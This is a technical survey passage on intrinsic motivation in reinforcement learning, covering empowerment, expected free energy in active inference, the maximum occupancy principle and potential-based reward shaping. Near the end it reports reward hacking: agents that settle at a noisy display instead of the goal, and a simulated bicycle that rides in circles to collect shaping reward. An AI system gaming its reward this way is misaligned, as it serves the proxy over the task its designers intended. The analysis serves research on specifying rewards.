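They estimated empowerment from recorded data and then tested the bonus on four kinds of task, such as guiding a four-legged robot through a maze and moving a cube with a robot arm. Apart from the bonus, the agent received a reward only for reaching the goal. Across nine combinations of task and dataset, the bonus improved learning in five and made little difference in the other four. They reduced the weight of the bonus steadily to zero over the first half of training because this worked better than keeping it constant.

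### What one equation adds

The unified equation still needs a hand-set weight, because it doesn't specify how much task reward a nat of control is worth. Only the ratio of the two weights, β/α, affects which policy is best, and it plays the same role as λ in the weighted sum. Leibfried and colleagues chose α = 10 and β = 0.1 after initial experiments on two of the robot tasks, and suggested that future work should vary the balance during training.

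A bonus that changes with the policy may have no consistent set of values, or several. Simply adding two rewards leaves this problem open, but the proof for the combined Bellman equation shows that exactly one consistent set exists. The equation also shows precisely how empowerment differs from the entropy bonus in soft actor-critic, and it gives the best policy in a form that an algorithm can calculate.

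The proof works because the log ratio cancels and its average is bounded. Other quantities have the same properties, so the proof does not show that empowerment is the right one to add. Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, used a very similar argument for plasticity, which measures how strongly an agent's observations influence its actions, roughly the reverse of empowerment. In one of their grids, the agent could cross a bridge either to a room where it could move freely or to a room where every action had a random result. It went to the random room, because unpredictable surroundings gave it more to respond to. Maximising empowerment would have favoured the other room. Both objectives have unique values and a convergence proof, so a designer needs another reason to choose between them. Lucas and Precup omit task reward and leave balancing it with plasticity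 and empowerment to future work.

Recent systems have also moved away from a single policy. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Empowered Agents* that the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm can't give exact solutions in large environments. They train one policy to carry out many distinguishable skills, which provides an estimate of how much control each state offers. A second policy learns to reach the states where that estimate is high. In Crafter, a game much like Craftax, this agent unlocked 7 or 8 of 22 achievements per game without task reward.

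The designers still had to decide what counted as control. In Crafter they measured only the agent's control over its inventory, because otherwise it could have gained empowerment from skills that deliberately lowered its health. In a football environment, a four-legged robot went to the middle of the pitch when they measured its control over everything, including its own joints, and to the ball when they measured only its control over the ball. A designer who wants the robot to play football can therefore build much of the task into the definition of empowerment, before choosing any weight.

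## Expected free energy as a single objective for information and preference

In Leibfried and colleagues' equation, the designer must choose how much weight to give control, measured in nats, relative to task reward. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, is meant to make that choice unnecessary. Its agents represent preferences as a probability distribution instead of using a separate reward. The appeal of an outcome and the information in an observation are then both logarithms of probabilities, so the agent can add them directly.

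### Preferences as probabilities

Active inference comes from neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which describes living things as keeping their observations unsurprising. *Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) defines the surprise of an observation *o* as −ln P(o), where P(o) is the probability that the agent's own model gives it. An observation with probability 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and one with probability 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6 nats.

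To calculate P(o), the agent would have to sum over every hidden state of the world that could have produced *o*, and there are usually far too many. Instead it minimises variational free energy, an upper bound on surprise that it can calculate. It does this through perception, adjusting its belief Q(s) about the hidden state *s* until the belief is as close as possible to the exact Bayesian posterior.

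Planning also needs a second distribution, P̃(o), because future observations haven't happened yet. The designer gives the agent this distribution, with high probabilities for the outcomes it should bring about. Sajid and colleagues treat reward as another kind of observation and make P̃(o) proportional to exp(U(o)), where U is the utility of the outcome, so one extra unit of utility makes an outcome about 2.72 times as probable.

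The expected free energy of an action *a* is

G(a) = −E[ ln P̃(o) ] − E[ KL( Q(s|o, a) ‖ Q(s|a) ) ]

Both averages are over the observations the agent predicts if it takes the action. The first is the expected log preference. The second is the expected information gain, because the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the agent's belief after the observation is from its belief before. The agent favours actions with a low G, which bring preferred outcomes, information or both.

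### A coin under a cup

Suppose a fair coin lies under a cup, and an agent can either lift the cup or eat a snack. The agent can never use what it learns about the coin. Its preference distribution assigns a probability of 0.4 to eating the snack, 0.3 to seeing heads and 0.3 to seeing tails. Eating the snack has an expected free energy of −ln 0.4 = 0.92. Lifting the cup has an expected free energy of −ln 0.3 − ln 2 = 1.20 − 0.69 = 0.51, where ln 2 is the expected information gain. The agent lifts the cup because that action has the lower expected free energy.

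It would do the same whenever the snack's advantage in log preference was below 0.69, meaning the snack was less than twice as probable as either face. With probabilities of 0.5 for the snack and 0.25 for each face, the two actions are equally good.

A Bayes-optimal agent that used the same log preferences as rewards would eat the snack even if its advantage were tiny, because useless information has no value for it. The two agents also choose differently when offered the unknown arm whose good version gives a reward of only 0.5. Pulling it instead of the safe arm reduces reward by 0.45 on average but provides 0.61 nats of information, so an agent that minimises expected free energy over one step pulls it if rewards count directly as log preferences.

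Minimising G differs from maximising reward even when the agent observes the full state. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, shows that G then reduces to the divergence between the outcomes the agent predicts and the outcomes it prefers. Suppose the agent's preferred distribution P̃ assigns 0.7 to food and 0.3 to nothing. A certain meal has G = −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.36. A lottery with a 70% chance of food matches the preferences exactly, so its G is 0 and the agent chooses the lottery. Sajid and colleagues explain that maximising reward means spending all the time in the best state, whereas an active inference agent tries to visit states in proportion to their preferred probabilities.

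### The argument for a single objective

Sajid and colleagues argue that most reinforcement learning algorithms need a setting to weigh intrinsic against extrinsic reward, and that active inference does not. On their account, preference and information are two parts of one quantity, which can equally well be divided in other ways. They add that the precision of the agent's priors (how sharply they peak) "plays an analogous role" to that of this setting.

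The agent also explores when there is no reward. If it prefers all outcomes equally, the first term of G is the same for every action, so it chooses actions only by the information they provide. Sajid and colleagues tested this in a version of FrozenLake, a small grid game in which the agent crosses ice to reach a goal. With the reward signal removed, their agent explored to improve its model, while a Q-learning agent did not. However, a Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, which acted on models drawn at random from its beliefs, explored in a similar way. Tracking uncertainty may therefore matter more in this experiment than the choice between active inference and reinforcement learning.

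*Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) makes the broader claim that the resulting behaviour is Bayes-optimal in the senses used in both decision theory, which concerns getting good outcomes, and experimental design, which concerns choosing the most informative experiment. On this view, lifting the cup isn't a mistake, because information is part of what the agent is supposed to obtain. A designer who cares only about the task has no reason to accept that standard unless it follows from something more basic.

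### Does curiosity follow from free energy?

Proponents have usually given such a reason. An agent that minimises free energy in the present, they argue, must also expect to minimise it in the future, and expected free energy is what it should therefore minimise when planning. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, dispute the last step. For a present observation, variational free energy is

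F = −E[ ln p(o|s) ] + KL( Q(s|o) ‖ Q(s) )

The first term rewards beliefs that explain the observation. The second penalises moving far from the prior belief, which discourages the agent from reading too much into one observation. If the agent averages the same formula over future observations, the second term becomes a penalty on expected information gain. An agent that minimised this average would pursue its preferences while learning as little as possible.

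Millidge and colleagues call the quantity the free energy of the future and set it beside the usual one:

free energy of the future = E[ ln Q(s|o) − ln p̃(o, s) ]

expected free energy = E[ ln Q(s|a) − ln p̃(o, s) ]

Here p̃(o, s) is the agent's model of the future, biased towards preferred outcomes. The formulas differ only in whether they use the belief before or after the observation, and their difference is exactly the expected information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the information term is "present by construction" and does not come from variational inference.

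The size of the penalty depends on how the designer builds the biased model. If p̃(o, s) = P̃(o)Q(s|o), as the formula for G above assumes, the belief after the observation cancels out of the free energy of the future. This leaves only −E[ln P̃(o)], so the agent is indifferent to information. Neither version of the model rewards curiosity, so the objection still holds.

Expected free energy also lacks the property that justified minimising variational free energy. Variational free energy is never below surprise, so pushing it down keeps surprise low. Expected free energy can be below expected surprise, so a low value doesn't guarantee low surprise. In the coin example, lifting the cup has an expected free energy of 0.51 but an expected surprise of 1.20 under the agent's preferences.

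Millidge and colleagues propose replacing expected free energy with the divergence between the futures the agent predicts and the futures it desires, over both states and observations. This objective keeps the information term and becomes ordinary variational free energy once the observation has arrived. It also adds an attraction to states with unpredictable observations, so an agent might be drawn to a screen full of noise.

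### Three replies from different directions

One answer, given by Da Costa (2023) in *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, starts from the physics of a randomly moving system that a boundary separates from its surroundings. If the system is large enough for random fluctuations in its own motion to be negligible, its most likely path minimises expected free energy. Wei notes that this type of derivation assumes that future actions and observations have matching entropy, and that nobody knows whether this holds in real environments. The result also describes what certain systems do, so a designer who is free to choose an objective would still need a reason to imitate them.

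Another reply is to keep ordinary variational free energy and change the model. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) add three "epistemic priors", which give higher probability to plans that leave many future states open, states with predictable observations, and observations that would teach the agent about its model. With these priors, minimising variational free energy amounts to minimising the average of G plus a penalty for changing beliefs.

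This answers the complaint that perception and planning need different formulas. It doesn't explain why the agent should be curious, because the curiosity now comes from the priors instead of the objective, and Nuijten and colleagues say they chose those priors to produce this result. The priors also depend on the beliefs that the agent is still working out, so it has to find beliefs and priors that are consistent with each other.

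*Distributional Active Inference* (Akgül, Baykal and colleagues, 2026) rederives the objective using causal inference and gets a different result. It treats replacing predicted observations with preferred ones as an intervention, which cuts the connection between observations and hidden states. The planning part of the resulting objective is log preference plus policy entropy, much like the soft actor-critic objective, and it contains no information gain. Free energy can therefore penalise information, reward it or leave it out, depending on the derivation, so the information term has to be justified by what it does for the agent.

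### The distance from the best reward maximiser

Wei accepts the formula for G and asks how much reward an agent loses by following it. The usual version evaluates fixed sequences of actions, as if the agent would not change its beliefs along the way. For example, suppose a T-shaped maze has a reward at the end of one arm and a cue that shows which arm it is. The plan "visit the cue, then go left" succeeds half the time, and so does "go left". A planner that compares only the expected rewards of fixed plans therefore assigns no value to the cue. A Bayes-optimal planner considers "visit the cue, then go to the arm it indicates", which always succeeds.

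The information term compensates by making the cue attractive in itself. Kolter and Ng's bonus did the same job for an agent that planned with a fixed belief. Wei proves upper limits on the return that each kind of agent can lose compared with the Bayes-optimal one. For the agent without the information term, the limit includes

(C + 1) γ R_max ε / (1 − γ)²

and the information term reduces it by

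(C + 1) ε / (1 − γ)

Here ε is the average information gained per step under the Bayes-optimal policy, R_max is the largest reward, and C limits how much more often the agent may reach any situation than the Bayes-optimal agent does. With R_max = 1, the information term lowers the coefficient of (C + 1)ε from 90 to 80 when γ = 0.9, and from 9,900 to 9,800 when γ = 0.99.

These are small reductions in a worst-case limit, and a lower limit does not guarantee a smaller loss. The proof also assumes that the agents expect to gain at least 2 nats at every step, but the coin provides only 0.69. An unchanging fact with 1,000 equally likely values contains 6.9 nats in all, enough for three such steps. Wei describes the assumptions as conservative and adds another, that preferences are strong enough to keep information from distracting the agent.

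In 2021, Friston and colleagues introduced sophisticated inference, in which the agent plans with the beliefs it will have after each future observation. The information term had made up for planning without those future beliefs. In sophisticated inference, the preference term already includes everything the agent could gain by using what it learns, so the information term rewards learning a second time. Wei concludes that this version no longer approximates the Bayes-optimal reward maximiser.

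Nuijten and colleagues compared five planners in the T-shaped maze and in a Reactivity Maze, where the agent's moves can fail at random. In the Reactivity Maze, the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the right goal, −1 for the wrong goal and 0.33 for a safe alternative. Each planner ran for 200 episodes in each maze.

| Planner | Success in T-maze | Visits to cue in Reactivity Maze | Mean reward in Reactivity Maze |
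|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 48% | 0% | 0.33 |
| Preferences, corrected for over-optimism about chance | 52% | 0% | 0.18 |
| Standard expected free energy | 100% | 66% | 0.56 |
| Sophisticated inference | 100% | 100% | 0.96 |
| Epistemic priors | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

Fixed plans did worst among the three methods with an information term, as Wei's analysis would suggest. Nuijten and colleagues also conclude that an agent needs epistemic priors to seek information reliably. However, the two planners without these priors could not anticipate using the cue, whereas a Bayes-optimal reward maximiser would.

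### Sharpness as a hidden weight

Designers usually start with a task reward R and have to turn it into preferences. They can set P̃(o) proportional to exp(kR(o)), where *k* controls how sharply the preferences favour high rewards. Minimising G is then the same as maximising kR plus information gain, or equivalently

R + (1/k) × information gain

This is the weighted sum again, with λ = 1/k. Suppose the snack has a reward of 1 and seeing either side of the coin has a reward of 0. At k = 1, the snack's advantage is 1 nat and the agent eats it. At k = 0.5, the advantage is 0.5 nats and the agent lifts the cup. As k grows, the agent approaches a pure reward maximiser. It also comes to prefer the certain meal to the lottery. If P̃ gives food a probability of 0.99, the certain meal has G = 0.01 and the lottery has G = 0.78.

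Expressing both terms in nats therefore doesn't settle their relative importance. If a designer multiplies every reward by 100, a reward maximiser behaves as before, but an active inference agent seeks information far less. Wei finds that an agent behaves Bayes-optimally only if its preferences make total reward outweigh total information, and how sharp those preferences must be depends on the environment.

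Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, take the opposite position. They study agents that can give up reward for observations before committing to a decision, and prove that minimising expected free energy with sophisticated planning is the same as maximising reward plus information gain with a weight of exactly 1. To avoid hidden tuning, they use the rewards directly instead of building a preference distribution. But this makes one unit of reward worth one nat, so whoever specified the rewards has set *k* to 1, probably without meaning to.

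In their own search over weights, 1 gave the highest reward in two of five environments and 0.5 in the other three. In one of those three, the agent with a weight of 1 explored too much. They also prove that a weight of 1 is sure to be large enough when a wrong decision loses much more reward than a right one earns. Suppose a right decision earns 1, a wrong one loses 5, and running a test that is correct 80% of the time reduces reward by 0.5. The test raises the expected result of the decision from −2 to −0.2, so even an agent that maximises only reward will run it. A weight of 1 is large enough in such cases because the agent would choose the test without any weight on information.

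Other work in active inference puts an explicit weight on information gain. In *Curiosity is Knowledge*, Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026) have the agent maximise β times information gain minus expected cost, where β is called the curiosity coefficient. They prove that the agent's beliefs move towards the truth and its total loss stays within a limit if β is at least the lowest ratio of expected cost to information gain among the available actions. If the action with the lowest ratio has an expected cost of 0.2 and an information gain of 0.1 nats, β must be at least 2 to meet this condition, so a fixed weight of 1 would be too small.

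Raising β also raises the limit on the loss. In a simple optimisation task that tested four values of β, the smallest, 0.3, gave the lowest loss. Li and colleagues also had agents locate the source of a chemical plume and estimate related quantities. The agents needed a larger β when sensor readings were less informative, but too large a value made the estimates worse. Li and colleagues advise starting with a moderate value and raising it only while the estimates improve.

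The guarantee about beliefs assumes that wrong hypotheses predict higher costs than the true one. If the agent has no preferences, all costs are zero and this assumption fails. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the case that proponents find most attractive, an agent that explores without any reward.

### Results on larger tasks

Some of the practical gains are large. In an 8 by 8 grid task, Cooper and Velasquez found that a planner using expected free energy succeeded in 66.5% of episodes, compared with 2.5% for one that used reward alone and looked equally far ahead. In a version of RockSample, a standard test in which a robot uses a noisy sensor to decide which rocks are worth collecting, expected free energy increased reward by 7.82 points. The benefit was greatest when the agent had many observations to choose from. A planner with a short horizon can overlook the value of an observation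 that becomes useful only beyond it. The information term compensates for this, much as the best internal reward helped Sorg's bird when it could plan only a few steps ahead.

Scaling the idea up with neural networks has been harder. In *Deconstructing deep active inference*, Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023) built several agents for a task with images of simple shapes, and only the ones that maximised reward solved it. The agent that minimised expected free energy kept choosing the action "down". Its information term favoured a close match between predicted and inferred states, so the agent did well on this term by learning to predict the results of one action. This rewarded predictability, which is nearly the opposite of curiosity. Champion and colleagues called the right form of the term an open question.

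By 2026, Nuijten and colleagues could run their method in DoorKey, a grid game in which the agent sees only nearby squares and has to find a key and unlock a door. The agents with and without epistemic priors both succeeded in 89% of episodes, but the agent with them took 31 steps on average and the agent without them took 27. The game has no separate cue to consult, and the agent sees the key and the door as it moves around.

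Akgül and colleagues judge that active inference has so far brought no major practical gains to the best reinforcement learning systems, and that most attempts have rederived familiar exploration bonuses. Their own algorithm uses active inference to group similar states in a learned representation, with substantial gains on a broad set of control tasks. Its objective has no information term, so these gains cannot have come from a reward for information.

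## The view that an intrinsic objective comes first and reward is a means

An active inference agent still needs a set of preferred outcomes. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) propose an agent that has none. Under their maximum occupancy principle, the agent aims only to keep acting in varied ways for as long as possible, and it eats because it can't move without energy.

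On this view, food matters because it lets an animal go on exploring. This reverses the usual account, in which curiosity evolved because it helps animals obtain food and other rewards. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization*, describes the reversal as the logical conclusion of the idea of intrinsic motivation.

### Entropy over whole paths

The agent chooses its policy to maximise

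V_π(s) = E [ Σ_t γ^t ( αH(A|s_t) + βH(S′|s_t, a_t) ) ]

Here H(A|s) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action in state *s*, and H(S′|s, a) is the entropy of the next state after action *a*. The weights are α > 0 and β ≥ 0. An unlikely action followed by an unlikely next state contributes the most.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues derive this formula by requiring that the gain from a step increase as its probability *p* decreases, and that it change smoothly with *p*. They also require that the average gain from two steps together equal the sum of the average gains from each. They prove that only −k ln p, with k > 0, satisfies these conditions. For example, steps with probabilities 1/2 and 1/4 form a path with probability 1/8, and when k = 1 the path's gain, ln 8, is the sum of the steps' gains, ln 2 and ln 4.

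Because the gains add up over time, the best values satisfy a Bellman equation:

V\*(s) = α ln Σ_a exp( [ βH(S′|s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} p(s′|s, a) V\*(s′) ] / α )

The best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to that action's exponential term in this sum. The equation has exactly one solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting values. Only the ratio β/α affects the policy. Most experiments use α = 1 and β = 0, so only the variety of actions counts toward the objective.

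With β = 0, this is the objective of soft actor-critic without any task reward. The agent moves at random if every state offers the same number of actions, but its behaviour is more structured when some states offer fewer.

### How eating follows from the equation

An absorbing state is one that the agent can never leave, such as death or an empty battery. The agent's only action in that state is to stay, so the entropy is zero at every step and the state's value is zero.

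Suppose γ = 0.9 and a living agent always has four possible moves. If it never died, it could collect ln 4 nats per step, for a discounted total of 13.86 nats. When it has plenty of energy, all four moves lead to states with nearly the same value, so it chooses each about a quarter of the time and wanders.

Now suppose the agent is next to food with one unit of energy left. One move leads to the food and a future worth 13.86, or 12.48 after discounting. The other three lead to death. The exponentials of the discounted values are 262,144 for eating and 1 for each alternative, so the agent fails to eat only about once in 87,000 times. Its behaviour has become almost deterministic, even though it gets no reward for food.

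The agent avoids danger in the same way. If one of the four moves carries a 10% chance of death and the others are safe, the agent chooses it 8.7% of the time instead of 25%. With γ = 0.99, the agent loses much more by dying, so it chooses that move only about once in 2.7 million times.

### Tests against agents that maximise survival

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared their agent with one that received a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive. In most experiments, they made the rewarded agent act at random often enough that both agents lived equally long on average.

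The first test used four connected rooms with 104 squares and food in one corner of each room. At each step, an agent chose from up to nine moves and lost one unit of energy. Food restored 10 units, up to a maximum of 100. Over 50,000 steps, the occupancy agent explored all four rooms, but went straight to food when its energy was low. The survival agent, which acted at random 45% of the time, mostly stayed near one food source. An agent that always moved at random died before seeing much of the rooms.

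The survival agent was at a disadvantage because it made random moves just as often when starving as when full, so it had to stay near food. It also had no reason to visit the other rooms. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of varying behaviour when it is safe, but it doesn't rule out that some reward could produce the same exploration.

In another test, a simulated mouse had to leave its home to eat while a cat chased it. The mouse often lured the cat around an obstacle and then ran to the unguarded food. The occupancy-maximising mouse went clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, while up to 90% of the survival-maximising mouse's circuits were clockwise. The occupancy-maximising mouse also ran from the cat when it had plenty of energy but risked capture when it was close to starving.

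The agents balanced a pole on a cart, and the episode ended if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees or the cart reached the edge of its track. The survival agent kept the pole nearly upright, while the occupancy agent swung it from side to side, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call dancing.

They also trained a simulated four-legged robot, using soft actor-critic with every reward set to zero. An episode ended if the robot's body dropped too low or rose too high. The robot learned to stand and walk, and sometimes jumped or spun. When they gave it limited energy and placed food some distance away, it walked directly to the food and then began to roam. The occupancy principle therefore also works with learned estimates in a complex body, although the height limits strongly favoured learning to stand.

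### When the agent can't see the food

In these experiments the agent knew the full state. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) replaced the state with what the agent can observe and its belief about the rest. The environment was a 5 by 5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Each source could be full or empty, and the agent could find out only by going there.

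The occupancy agent moved widely between the two food sources when its energy was above about 15 units, out of a maximum of 30, and headed for food when it was lower. A comparison agent, which used active inference, had equal preferences for all locations and energy levels except zero energy. A setting controlled how consistently this agent chose its best action. At a setting where both agents lived about equally long, the occupancy agent travelled between the sources 13.3 times per 1,000 steps and the active inference agent 3.8 times. Making the active inference agent's choices more consistent lengthened its life but kept it closer to one source.

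Unsurprisingly, the occupancy agent did better on a measure very close to its own objective. The active inference agent also had little reason to travel in the grid, because the only uncertainty was about the food. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect the active inference agent to explore more broadly in environments with more uncertainty. Their occupancy agent, with β = 0, gets no reward for information and may skip informative actions.

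### One objective above drives and goals

Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026), in *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, build a general account of behaviour on this idea. They distinguish three levels:

- The objective never changes. It might be to occupy as many paths as possible.
- A drive, such as thirst, is a temporary need that serves the objective.
- A goal is a plan with an end point that satisfies a drive, such as walking to one of two nearby wells.

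Once the animal has drunk, both the goal and the thirst disappear, but the objective remains and will produce new drives later.

They argue that this structure avoids an infinite regress. A single fixed reward such as food would lead to repetitive behaviour. If an animal has several rewards, something has to decide which one is active, and something else has to decide how that decision is made. They call this the "homungoalus" problem, after the homunculus, an imaginary person inside the head who would need another person inside his own head. Palm and Schwenker's proposal, in which the urgency of each motive rises and falls, has the same problem because something has to set the rates. A permanent objective ends the regress because every drive and goal exists to serve it.

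But any permanent objective would end the regress, including an extrinsic one. Moreno-Bote and colleagues themselves mention survival as a possible alternative. Singh and colleagues' work suggests another, that evolution selects a fixed set of rewards and the regress ends outside the animal. The choice of entropy therefore needs separate support, and the main evidence for it is that behaviour stays varied.

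A reward maximiser that fully knows its environment can always act optimally with a deterministic policy, whereas an occupancy maximiser keeps varying its actions. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues give the examples of mice, which still make occasional random choices in simple tasks after long training, and adult male birds, which vary their songs more when alone than when courting. Both examples fit occupancy maximisation, but neither rules out reward maximisation. A mouse may vary its choices because its environment could change, and a bird singing alone may be practising.

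### Giving the agent a task

The objective doesn't refer to any task, so it isn't clear how a designer could get the agent to do one. Moreno-Bote and colleagues use a dishwashing robot to show how arbitrary hand-written rewards are. The designer has to weigh speed against breakages, energy use and noise, and the weights may be wrong if the robot moves to a student canteen with no delicate glasses. But a robot that maximised occupancy would have no reason to wash dishes.

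One reply is to make the agent's survival depend on the task, for example by letting the robot recharge only after washing dishes. An experiment in the preprint of the 2024 paper shows how this could work. An occupancy agent with a small energy store ate often, while one with a large store mostly ignored food. Changing the size of the store had a very similar effect to changing the weight of a food reward relative to entropy in an ordinary agent.

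The size of the energy store would then serve the same purpose as λ, and the designer would still have to set it. The robot would also wash only as many dishes as it needed to keep moving, and would stop if it found another way to recharge. Belikov likewise suggests using limited energy to prevent intrinsically motivated agents from settling into unproductive routines, but has not yet tested this.

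### The weight on unpredictable results

The ratio β/α is also a free parameter. It has no effect in a deterministic environment, because the result of each action is certain, but it can change behaviour substantially in a stochastic one. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made all movement in one of the four rooms random, agents with a larger β spent more time there. More farsighted agents spent less time there, because they couldn't reliably reach food from that room.

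In another experiment, the agent could open or close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. With β = 0 the fence was open about half the time, and with β = 1 almost all the time. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism. But the agent benefits only from the unpredictability of the pet's position, so it would open the fence even if the pet were safer inside.

They see the parameter β as an advantage, because people and animals sometimes seek uncertainty and sometimes avoid it. A negative β also approximates empowerment, since it favours actions with predictable results. But a theory that allows both attraction and avoidance predicts neither until someone chooses a value for β, and the zero used in most of the experiments is one such choice.

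### Which actions and endings count

The designer also decides what counts as a separate action. In the earlier example, actions *a* and *b* lead to room X and *c* leads to an equally valuable room Y. An occupancy agent with β = 0 visits X two-thirds of the time, only because the designer listed two actions that lead there. Moreno-Bote and colleagues acknowledge an extreme case, the "grand roulette", in which a gambler plays forever because the wheel offers so many possible bets. A choice among 1,000 bets can provide 6.9 nats of entropy per step, compared with 2.2 for a choice among nine moves in a grid.

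The number of actions matters because of an identity that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues use in comparing their objective with others:

H(A|s) = ln |A(s)| − KL( π(·|s) ‖ uniform )

Here |A(s)| is the number of actions available in state *s*, and the last term measures how far the policy is from choosing them all equally often. With β = 0, the occupancy agent therefore behaves exactly like an agent that receives a reward of ln |A(s)| per step and is penalised for departing from random choice. With nine moves available, this reward is about 2.2 per step while the agent is alive and zero once it is dead. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues kept only the penalty, the agent had no preference for staying alive and soon died.

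They define a reward as extrinsic if it doesn't depend on the policy or on the transition probabilities. By that definition, ln |A(s)| is an extrinsic reward for having more actions available. The reversal is therefore partly a difference in description, because a fixed reward for staying alive and mobile, combined with a preference for random movement, would produce the same behaviour.

Moreno-Bote and colleagues reject a related suggestion, that absorbing states are states with an infinitely negative reward. They point out that an agent with such a reward would stay as far from danger as possible and behave deterministically, whereas an occupancy agent uses all the space it safely can. This is a good reply to the idea that a penalty for dying is enough by itself, but it doesn't apply to a finite reward for living combined with a preference for random movement, which together produce exactly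 the occupancy agent's behaviour.

The remaining choice is which states are absorbing. A stricter limit on the pole's angle would have left less room for dancing. Moreno-Bote and colleagues argue that an animal's body determines these limits, and that thirst and pain signal that the animal is near them. A robot's designer has to choose at least some of the limits, and the limits cover only events that end the robot's own activity. With β = 0, the robot would avoid breaking a dish only if a broken dish left it with fewer things to do.

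## Does adding an intrinsic reward change what the agent finally does?

A designer who adds an intrinsic reward to help a robot learn to wash dishes usually hopes that this reward will stop influencing the robot's behaviour once it can do the job. Whether this happens depends on what the intrinsic reward measures and how heavily the designer weights it.

Suppose an agent can settle in one of two places. The goal gives a task reward of 1 per step. A display of random images gives an intrinsic reward of 0.5 per step, which never fades because the agent can't learn to predict the images. If the intrinsic reward is weighted by λ and the discount factor γ is 0.9, staying at the goal is worth 10 and staying at the display is worth 5λ, so the display is worth more once λ exceeds 2. The policy that maximises the weighted sum therefore earns the full task return of 10 at λ = 1.9 and no task return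 at λ = 2.1. More training doesn't help, because it makes the agent more likely to find that policy.

Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent settles on behaviour that scores well on the combined reward but worse on the task. Lidayan and colleagues produced it in an environment of eight states in a row, with a task reward at the far end and a noisy display near the start. A Q-learning agent with a prediction-error reward reliably ended up at the display when watching it gave an average intrinsic reward of at least 1 per step.

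### Bonuses that return in every episode

A bonus that fades for good can't bias the agent forever, but some bonuses start afresh in each episode. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, analyse one in DoorKey, the grid game with a key and a locked door. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and the nth visit to a square within an episode gives α/n. An agent next to the goal, on a square it has visited n times, gains by waiting one more step if

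α/(n + 1) > 1 − γ

The left side is the next bonus, and the right side is what the agent loses by reaching the goal a step later. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, the agent gains by waiting three steps on a square it has just entered, but with α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, it never gains by waiting.

The results fitted this analysis. After 10 million training steps, the agent with the bonus took 62 steps per episode at the first setting and 37 at the second. An agent without a bonus took 36 at the second setting but never learned the task at the first. The bonus made learning possible but also made the final policy slower, so a designer would want to keep the help with learning without the slowdown.

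### A reward that cancels out

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies which added rewards leave the best policies unchanged. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), an agent riding a simulated bicycle prompted this work. Its designers rewarded the agent for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward on each lap without reaching the goal.

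Their solution, potential-based shaping, gives every state *s* a number φ(s), its potential. For moving from *s* to *s′*, the agent receives the extra reward

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

The bicycle would still gain by approaching the goal, but it would pay for moving away again. Over a long run of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] + …

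The terms γφ(s₁) and −γφ(s₁) cancel, as do those for every later state. After T steps, only γ^T φ(s_T) − φ(s₀) is left, and the first term goes to zero as T grows. The total is therefore −φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. Every action available in a state loses the same amount of value, so the best action doesn't change.

Suppose the display has a potential of 5 and every other state has a potential of 0. With γ = 0.9, walking up to the display gives the agent 4.5. Each step it stays gives 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5, which adds up to −4.5 after discounting if it stays forever. If it leaves on the next step, it gets −5, which is also −4.5 after discounting. Either way, the discounted rewards from the visit sum to zero at any value of λ.

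The theorem holds only if the potential depends only on the state and stays fixed during training, and the γ in the formula is the one in the agent's return. If the task never ends, the potential must also be bounded. When an episode ends, no later term cancels the last potential, so an agent that finished a ten-step episode at the display would keep 0.9¹⁰ × 5 ≈ 1.74. The usual remedy, which Grześ published in 2017, is to set the potential to zero at the end of every episode.

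Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other kind of change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive number, can make a worse policy look best in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

### Why curiosity doesn't fit the theorem

Most intrinsic rewards depend on the agent's history, so they aren't fixed functions of the state and a designer can't simply use them as φ.

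In 2012, Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem to potentials that change over time. The extra reward becomes γφ_{k+1}(s′) − φ_k(s), where *k* is the step. It still cancels, as long as the agent uses the same version of the potential when it enters a state and when it leaves. Bahrpeyma points out that agents learning from stored experience can easily break this rule. Suppose a state's novelty has dropped from 1 to 0.2. If the agent updates the amount added on entering but not the amount subtracted on leaving, it gains 0.2 and loses 1, so the state carries an unintended penalty.

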